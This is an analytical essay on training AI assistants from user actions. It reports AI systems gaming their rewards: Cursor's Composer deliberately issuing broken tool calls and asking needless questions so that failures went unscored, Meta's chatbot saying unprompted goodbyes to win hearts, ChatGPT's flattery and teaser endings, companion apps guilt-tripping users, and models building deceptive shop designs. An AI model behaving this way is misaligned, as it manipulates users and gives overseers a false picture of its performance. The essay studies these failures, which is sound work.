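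The results were similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets' tone and politics instead of the readers. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because people find accounts to follow through the ranked feed and then see those accounts in the chronological one. Creators may also have learned to write angrier tweets, which would appear in both feeds.

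### Do actions reveal what people want?

Economists often treat choices as the best evidence of what people want, an idea known as revealed preference. On this view, Twitter's users wanted the angry tweets but would not admit it, and the time they spent reading political fights is better evidence than their saying they would prefer fewer of them. Users could also have switched to the chronological feed, and on average they rated the ranked feed slightly higher.

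Surveys do have this weakness, and Milli and colleagues cannot rule it out. But an action can reveal a desire for something other than more of the same. Someone who replies to an insult probably wants to answer it. A ranking that rewards replies will supply more insults, whether the person enjoyed the exchange or hated it. Anyone who claims that users secretly enjoy anger also has to explain why the same people were willing to say that they wanted other tweets from the ranked feed.

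Ranking by what users say they want also has a drawback. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted among the roughly twenty they had rated. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed dropped tweets by the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

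This was a simulation with very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of them. With a larger pool, users might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents. When a user wanted several tweets equally, favoring the less hostile ones greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing users more tweets from their own side. Still, a system that measured approval perfectly could give people a flattering picture of their own side.

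The audit only partly settles the argument about revealed preference, because the two feeds contained different tweets. In a cleaner test, everyone would get the same offer, and only the difficulty of refusing it would vary.

### The same offer on different screens

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces that designers knowingly build to confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into an action. The paper reports two experiments on dark patterns with large samples of American adults. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results under the same title to California's privacy regulator.

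The first experiment looked like a survey about privacy. After ten minutes of questions, the researchers falsely told participants that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, with a free trial and then a monthly fee. They explained the deception at the end. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)", and the only alternative was "Other options". Anyone who chose that then had to tick a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive design also showed up to three screens of information with ten-second countdowns, and then required participants to confirm their choice once more.

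| Design | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Quit the survey | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | – | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, about 11% of each group would have accepted on the plain screen. So at least 14 of every 25 people who accepted under the mild design did so because of the design, as did at least 26 of every 37 under the aggressive one. A company that took acceptance as a sign of demand would conclude that the aggressive screen had made the plan more than three times as popular.

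In the second experiment, with 3,777 people, half the participants got an extra question asking whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. About 33% answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only about 17% later said that they had accepted, so about half of the acceptances came from people who did not know what they had agreed to. A defender of revealed preference could reply that the recommendation had persuaded people and that they were glad of it, but this is hard to believe for at least this design.

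Price made little difference in the same experiment. Acceptance was 19.8% when the plan cost $8.99 a month and 17.3% when it cost $38.99, a gap that was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against dark patterns because the first month was free and about 74% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. But people who plan to cancel often forget, and Strahilevitz thinks the 74% probably overstates how many would cancel.

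The mild design drew hardly any more anger than the plain screen. In the second experiment, putting the price in small grey print and claiming that only three places were left both improved people's mood compared with the control. A company that relied on complaints to catch bad designs would remove the aggressive version and keep the mild one.

The dark patterns also had a larger effect on people with less education. In the second experiment, acceptance rose from 7.2% on the plain screen to 17.8% with dark patterns among people with no more than a high school education, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a university degree. A single average propensity for all users would not show this difference.

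A survey with an invented product may exaggerate how carelessly people click, but Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied ordinary browsing. They gave volunteers a browser extension that varied the cookie-consent requests they saw on websites. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised consent the most, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects.

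### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so they persuade users through conversation rather than buttons. Users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps responded to these goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged which replies used emotional pressure.

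| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, hinted at an unspecified benefit of staying, or described physically holding the user back.

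Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or add-ons, and longer use helps all three. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no add-ons at the time. This fits the idea that commercial incentives produced the pressure, but one exception is weak evidence. The replies don't show whether the companies trained for them, wrote them into the companions' instructions, or got them by accident from models that had learned to imitate dramatic fiction.

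To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, assigned at random, and participants could stop immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the user | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
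| She needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user is leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 |
| The user has not answered her | 1.46 | 55 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| She wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The researchers then asked participants how the reply had made them feel, to see which feelings explained the extra messages. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and anger contributed to the number of messages after every manipulative reply. Anger did not make people stay longer, which suggests that they sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase, although guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

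The number of messages users send can be a misleading measure of engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had written again after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. About 43% contained a polite answer, often from people who seemed anxious not to hurt the chatbot's feelings. Counting messages alone would record "I really have to go" as continued engagement. This is a particular problem for the revealed-preference argument, because the reply taken as evidence that users want to stay is often a statement that they are leaving.

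In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. Needy or coercive replies had the largest effect. An app that tracked retention over months might drop these tactics, but the "one more thing" reply would be harder to detect this way. It drew the most messages by far, and only 4.1% of the coded conversations that followed it contained a negative reaction, against 32.6% for the grabbed-arm reply. Like the mild screens in the privacy survey, it worked well and annoyed few people. A reward that adds points for messages and subtracts them for complaints would favour it over every other reply in the experiment.

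### What carries over to a language model

The companion experiment comes closest to a trained chatbot, because one sentence of ordinary chat changed how often users wrote back. However, the researchers chose Jessie's replies, so the experiment measures how much reward is available to a policy but not how quickly it would find that reward.

A chat assistant can use a form of clickbait by ending its answer with a promise of something more, as ChatGPT came to do. The user has to write back to find out whether the next message is worth having, just as a reader has to click on a headline to find out whether the article is worth reading. Copying an answer is different, because the user normally reads the answer first.

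In Immorlica and colleagues' game, creators spend resources on quality and compete with one another. A policy spends nothing on quality, but training probably finds a habit such as ending with a hook more easily than it finds better reasoning. A policy also doesn't need rivals, because its own outputs compete with one another during training. If hooks are easier to find, the best answers may also contain them, so a developer can't rule out bait by confirming that answers have improved.

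A policy also has more freedom than Twitter's ranking, which could only promote tweets that somebody had written. It writes new text for each user and can learn to word it differently for different people, which matters if some are much easier to steer than others. A chatbot's developer does have an advantage over Facebook, which had to discourage millions of independent authors after they had published. The developer controls the reward and can penalise bait before release, but still has to recognise it, and would find it as hard as Facebook's reviewers did to tell an unnecessary request from a useful one.

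Some dark patterns depend on controls that a chat reply lacks, such as preselected boxes and countdown timers. But language models now also write web pages, which can include these controls. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models to build 1,080 parts of online shops, such as deal banners and membership cancellation forms. Designers inspected the results and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them.

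Instructions to maximise sales, time on site and similar measures raised the share of deceptive parts by 15.8 percentage points compared with a prompt that did not mention anyone's interests. Instructions based on good usability lowered it by only 5.8 points, which implies that nearly half of the parts built under them were still deceptive. In a follow-up test, a prompt about human values worked better than one about usability or one that told the model to avoid deceptive designs.

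Chen and colleagues changed only the prompts and did not train the models on shoppers' clicks. The models had already learned these designs, probably from the many real shops that use them. A policy trained on clicks would therefore start out producing dark patterns often enough for training to reinforce them.

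## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user actions?

Meta and Cursor have both published accounts of training a deployed assistant on its users' actions. Meta rewarded its chatbot for drawing heart reactions, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Cursor rewarded its coding agent according to how programmers responded to its work, and the agent learned habits that kept its failures from counting in its score. Both companies also reported gains, but it is hard to tell how much those gains benefited users.

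### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Han and colleagues call a Love reaction. They wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test this link, they checked which new users were still active in their second week, controlling for first-day usage. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

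This is weak support for training on hearts. People who like a chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more often, so getting an extra heart from someone may not make them more likely to return. Even if hearts themselves made people stay, the effect would be tiny. The most successful model in the study raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

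The researchers then trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. They raised the share of responses with hearts in this data to 10% because hearts are so rare. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. But the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

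Meta trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training reinforced the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

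| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users left about 1,000 hearts per million prompts on the baseline, 1,097 on the moderate version and 1,280 on the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that prompts are independent, but one user can leave several hearts. The aggressive version's gain is too large to be due to chance.

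The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so its prediction that users would leave more hearts was roughly right. A policy that had only exploited errors in the reward model would have gained little in the live test.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The farewells came from users' habit of reacting as a conversation ends. In a typical sequence from the old logs, a satisfied user would say thanks, the chatbot would say goodbye, and the user would leave a heart. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring response said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell.

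Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A question such as "How can I help you further?" invites a reply, whereas a user can simply react to a closing statement and leave.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Messages containing "bye" had drawn hearts at only twice the average rate, and the aggressive version added about two such messages per hundred responses, so they would account for about 2 points of the rise. The most likely explanation for the rest is tone. Han and colleagues found that the responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

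Shorter conversations could also have contributed to the 28% rise, because the live test counted hearts per prompt. If each conversation drew the same number of hearts but ended sooner, hearts per prompt would rise without any user leaving an extra one. Conversations would have to be 22% shorter to explain the whole rise. Training scored single responses, so it didn't directly reward shorter conversations, but the live measure would have included their effect. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

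Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, which they describe as a healthy balance. Yet the moderate version already showed more than half of the aggressive version's increase in goodbyes and the same drop in follow-up questions. The aggressive version was easier to catch because its repetition looked absurd to a reader. A slightly early goodbye looks normal in a single conversation, so the habit shows up only in a count across many conversations.

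### Did users approve more?

The study measured only hearts, so it cannot show which factor rose, approval or the propensity of approving users to leave a heart. If users approved of 60% of the baseline's messages, as in the earlier example, a 28% increase in hearts would have required either approval to rise to 77% with propensity unchanged, or propensity to rise from one in 600 approving users to one in 470 with approval unchanged. The second change seems far easier to produce by changing the tone.

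The helpfulness score is also evidence against a large rise in approval. On the standard scale for reward models, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. But the score predicts what trained annotators would choose, and Han and colleagues began their project because annotators' preferences may differ from users'. Someone who comes to the chatbot for company may be better off with a warmer reply that an annotator would find less useful. Surveying a random sample of users in each group would have helped to settle whether approval rose much.

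A different team, Nie and colleagues, trained Meta's AI characters and relied less on user actions. They also tried predicting hearts, but ended up using only predicted replies and thumbs-ups, and only to help select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, because the records of user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They say that how to use such records in reinforcement learning is an open question.

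The reward could still be over-optimised despite the use of annotators. The reward model overrated the twelfth version of the characters on user traffic, but preferred it in only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations with Meta's testers. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sources, as a warning.

### How Composer's failures went unscored

Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. It is trained mostly in simulated coding environments, then on live use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Simulation also allows many attempts at the same task, while a live request gives only one. Cassano says Cursor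 looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, but he declines to describe the reward used in Composer's training.

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid a bad reward during live training. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, which kept the failure from being penalized.

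Suppose Composer gets 700 easy tasks, which it completes 90% of the time, and 300 hard ones, which it completes 20% of the time. It can try them all, or issue a broken call on 200 of the hard ones.

| | Tries every task | Issues a broken call on 200 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that count towards the score | 1,000 | 800 |
| Tasks completed | 690 | 650 |
| Recorded success rate | 69% | 81% |

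The recorded success rate rises by 12 points although users get 40 fewer completed tasks.

A policy can learn a habit from examples that never enter its training data. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. An honest attempt at a hard task with a 20% chance of success then gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Other outputs become more likely as a result, and broken calls were the only kind that training never discouraged, because they were discarded. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, discarding an example has the same effect on average as giving it a reward of 0, which is better than −0.6. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then get −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

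Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Like the travel assistant that kept asking about the budget, it earned more reward by asking whenever an edit was likely to score badly, even if the request was clear. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise unnecessary ones. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

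In both cases, the policy gained by changing which outcomes got a score. When it made a broken call, it failed at the task, but the failure dropped out of the data. When it asked a question, it produced no edit for anyone to judge. Neither habit required users to react more readily to good work, so neither is a propensity shift in the strict sense. Both still break the link between reward and approval, because leaving the worst outcomes out of the record makes the policy look better than it is.

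Penalising questions too heavily would lead the agent to make too many edits rather than too few, so Cursor has to watch for both. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for "eager editing", in which the user asks a question and the agent should answer without changing the code.

### What Composer's results show

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic and reported that training on user actions increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. It also reported 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and a 10.3% drop in response time.

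*Continually improving our agent harness*, a post by Heule and Katz about the software around Cursor's agents, explains how the company tracks the first two kinds of evidence. Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

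A policy could raise the Keep Rate by asking unnecessary questions. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80 of them. If it asks a question in place of the ten riskiest edits, and users would have kept three of those, the rate rises from 80% to 86% (77 of 90), even though the remaining edits are no better. To rule this out, Cursor would need to report the share of requests that led to an edit alongside the share of edits that users kept.

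Users sent fewer dissatisfied messages, which makes it more likely that the agent really improved, since programmers would probably complain if it kept avoiding work. But the gains are small, Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and users may have complained less partly because the agent was faster.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Under the example reward for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, if the reward is a for an accepted suggestion, −b for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, the threshold is b / (a + b), so a developer can set any threshold by choosing a and b.

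Jackson and colleagues preferred to train Tab itself, so that it would learn not to produce bad suggestions. They contrast this with an older method in GitHub Copilot, which used a separate small model to score each situation and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%.

The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion saves. Mozannar and colleagues worked it out as

threshold = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

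A suggestion that appears instantly, takes 3 seconds to check and would save 15 seconds of writing is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. For a longer suggestion that takes 10 seconds to check and would save 90, the threshold is 11%. For a fragment that takes 1 second to check and would save 2, it is 50%. A fixed threshold of 25% would therefore show too many fragments and hide some useful long suggestions. Cursor accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce this problem.

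Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well from their logs, so they used the chance of acceptance alone. In data from 21 programmers, a model given the programmer's current activity, such as debugging or planning new code, predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% without that information. This is direct evidence that whether a user acts depends on their readiness as well as on the quality of the output.

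### Fewer suggestions, higher acceptance

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Better suggestions could explain this, but so could showing fewer bad ones. If Cursor had kept the old model and removed only suggestions that programmers would have rejected, cutting the total by 21%, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27% (1 / 0.79 − 1).

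GitHub has published similar figures for three updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes changes to existing code. The last two columns below follow from the published changes, assuming each acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted | Rise in acceptance rate from hiding only rejected suggestions |
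|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% | +27% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | – |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% | +23% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% | +32% |

Only Copilot's April update had a large increase in accepted suggestions, and withholding suggestions cannot explain it. Tab and Copilot's May update did about as well as a perfect filter would have. Real filters make mistakes, and Mozannar and colleagues' filter, for example, would have hidden some suggestions that programmers accepted. To match a perfect filter, Tab probably had to improve some of the suggestions it still showed or make them easier to accept.

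Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, and GitHub made its May update partly because developers had complained about too many suggestions. GitHub also reports that developers hid suggestions 20% less often after the update. But none of these figures shows whether programmers finished their work faster or wrote better code.

Fewer suggestions and higher acceptance do not by themselves show that a policy has exploited its reward. GitHub's reinforcement learning for this feature used a large language model to judge each edit, with instructions about what makes a suggestion good. The company used acceptance to decide which versions to release. Selecting releases this way can still favour versions that provoke acceptance, but much more slowly than training on every keystroke. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and released none.

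### Is kept code a better measure than accepted code?

*Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar's team, found that programmers often accepted suggestions before checking them, which inflated acceptance rates. It recommended measuring the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the codebase. GitHub's move from measuring acceptance alone to counting the accepted characters that programmers keep follows the same reasoning.

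However, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that Copilot's acceptance rate tracked programmers' own reports of their productivity better than measures of how much code survived did, the opposite of what this reasoning would predict. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that a rough draft the programmer rewrites can be more useful than an obvious line the programmer keeps.

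These findings can both be right. People who find Copilot useful may accept more of its suggestions, which would make acceptance a good guide to who is benefiting. Acceptance could still be a bad training target because it favors short fragments. Counting kept characters instead favors longer code, and could encourage output like the comment-padding in an early version of GitHub's new model.

When agents write whole features, even careful reviewers may accept the work before its problems appear. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by the coding agent Claude Code, of which maintainers accepted 83.8%. It notes that the acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether quality holds up over months, as small faults accumulate.

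### Do real users make hacks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

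That last point assumes what needs to be shown. When Composer's reward ignored broken tool calls, it did not capture what users wanted, and the policy raised the reward by doing less work. A programmer may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's system discarded the example along with any sign of the annoyance. Jackson and colleagues say they discovered the unnecessary questions through their own monitoring, and they do not mention complaints.

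Simulated training also has more protection against reward hacking than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removed a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools. While training Composer 2 in simulation, the company also noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. In both simulation and live use, engineers found the hacks by looking at the model's behaviour as well as its score.

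Training on live use has two advantages. First, Cassano says models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Second, a programmer whose code crashes will often paste in the error message, which gives the model's developer evidence of a failure that no one had thought to test for.

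An outside group tried to reproduce Tab's training but did not have enough users to test this argument. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) used a language model instead of programmers to score each completion from 0 to 10. After training, the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9, passing that of a model about twenty times its size. The smaller model may have learned to write better code, or only to write completions that the scoring model rates highly.

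Meta's experience is the clearest evidence against relying on users to restrain a policy. Users left more hearts on the version that said goodbye too often, and anyone it annoyed had no way to lower the reward. Withholding a heart made no difference because 999 messages in 1,000 got none anyway. Users can restrain a policy only if they notice the problem and their reaction lowers the reward. Programmers are more likely to notice problems than people chatting for company, because they often see broken code fail. But a security hole or a tangled design may take months to cause trouble, and by then a system that updates every five hours will have gone through hundreds of rounds of training.

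## Did ChatGPT learn flattery and teaser endings from user signals?

Meta and Cursor each traced a bad habit to a particular reward, but the causes are harder to establish for ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made it flatter users, and in March 2026 users complained that its answers ended in teasers, much like clickbait headlines. Both habits could plausibly draw more activity from users, so people suspected that training on user signals had produced them. OpenAI has said that user feedback probably contributed to the flattery. It has not explained the teasers, though a small outside test suggests that a changed instruction caused them.

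### The update that flattered

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before every conversation) to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

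The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

Changes to a reward that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by −0.2(1 − w) + 0.5w, or 0.7w − 0.2. Flattery therefore raises the total once w exceeds about 29%. If one change gives feedback a weight of 15%, flattery still lowers the total, but a second change of the same size brings the weight to 30%, and flattery then raises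 the total.

OpenAI says that each change "may have played a part" and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

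However, the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, Fortune reported at the time. OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in the April update, it cannot explain the flattery in March.

An older user signal may have contributed to this behavior. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the signals in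 later updates despite warnings from some colleagues. User signals therefore probably contributed to both versions, but it's unclear how much, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a GPT-4o trained without them.

### Did users approve of the flattery?

Before the release, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

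The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team told the reporters that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The ordinary offline tests generally looked good, and OpenAI decided the users' response outweighed the testers' unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

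HH's win in the A/B test suggests that flattery raised users' approval, not just their tendency to react. When a user picks between two responses, a response gains little from being easy to copy or from arriving when people tend to react. Thumbs ratings are harder to interpret, because flattery may make users more likely to press the button as well as more satisfied. No published data separates the two effects.

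This kind of approval can be short-sighted. One user mockingly asked HH about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". Someone who asked seriously might rate that answer highly, then regret it after signing a lease. Correcting the ratings for action propensity would not help, because the user did approve of the answer when rating it. The remedy would be to ask for the rating later, or to ask someone who knows the restaurant trade. Meta's premature goodbyes were a different problem, since they could draw heart reactions from users whose opinion of the answer had not changed.

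The hostile public reaction to HH is compatible with the A/B test result, because the test reports averages. A version that wins 55% of comparisons still loses 45%, and with hundreds of millions of users, that is enough for many people to complain. Such a test also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong dislike. And users who like the praise on the first day may find it annoying a few days later.

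### The teaser endings of March 2026

On 7 March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit began sharing answers that ended with teasers for further information. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without identifying it. Another ended with an offer to reveal a "life changing hack". Some users said that when they accepted such an offer, the promised information never came or did not exist.

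Unlike a plain offer of further help, such as "I can also convert this recipe to metric", a teaser doesn't reveal what the next message will contain. The "one more thing" reply in the companion-app experiment is an example.

OpenAI responded on 16 March with an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The examples include "You'll never believe…" and the much milder "If you want…". The entry doesn't mention any other model or give a cause. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that its writer could already see a difference the next day.

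One theory is that ChatGPT learned teaser endings through training or testing on users' follow-up messages. MediaCat UK suggests that if people in tests asked more questions after seeing a hook, ChatGPT may have come to use hooks more. The timing of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published four days before the Reddit discussion, gives this some support. It says the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, and has fewer "unnecessary dead ends". But the feedback could include complaints that employees read as well as training data, and a dead end may be a needless refusal. OpenAI was also preparing to sell advertising, which gave it a reason to want longer conversations, but this doesn't show how the phrases got into the answers.

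### What happened without a system prompt

The case for a changed instruction comes from a test by a researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports that the teasers disappeared when the researcher ran models directly, without a system prompt. Several GPT-5 models gave 450 answers to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers on the ChatGPT website, and none contained one. Neither did any of 864 answers to randomly selected questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of chatbot requests. A language model sorted these answers and labelled three as bait, but the researcher read those three and reclassified them.

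The researcher also noticed that the teasers seemed to start in several ChatGPT models at once and to stop in all of them by 17 March. A shared instruction would explain this more simply than separate training runs that all went wrong at the same time. But the evidence for a simultaneous start is weak, because it comes from the dates of Twitter posts.

Not all of the 864 runs are relevant to ChatGPT, because 372 came from Google's and Anthropic's models. None came from the full GPT-5.4.

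| Model | Runs | Teasers | Plain offers of more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 126 | 0 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0 | 57% |
| Three Claude models | 142 | 0 | 16–18% |
| Two Gemini models | 230 | 0 | 6–7% |

GPT-5.3-Chat is the closest by name to the model in OpenAI's note. Finding no teasers in 126 runs puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. The 450 runs lower that limit to about 0.7%, but only for a question about raking. A habit as common as the complaints implied should have appeared at least a few times in these runs.

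A bigger weakness is that the researcher does not say when the runs without a system prompt took place. The researcher saw teasers on the website on 16 March and could not reproduce them on 17 March. If the runs came after OpenAI had changed the model itself, they do not show how it behaved before the change.

The result also depends on what counts as a teaser. OpenAI's examples include "If you want…", which could also open the plain offers in the last column. Under that broader definition, the two small GPT-5.4 models may have been writing teasers without being told to. Training could have taught them to end with an offer, and a new system prompt could then have turned those offers into teasers. The researcher concedes that a latent tendency from reinforcement learning may have made the behaviour easy to trigger.

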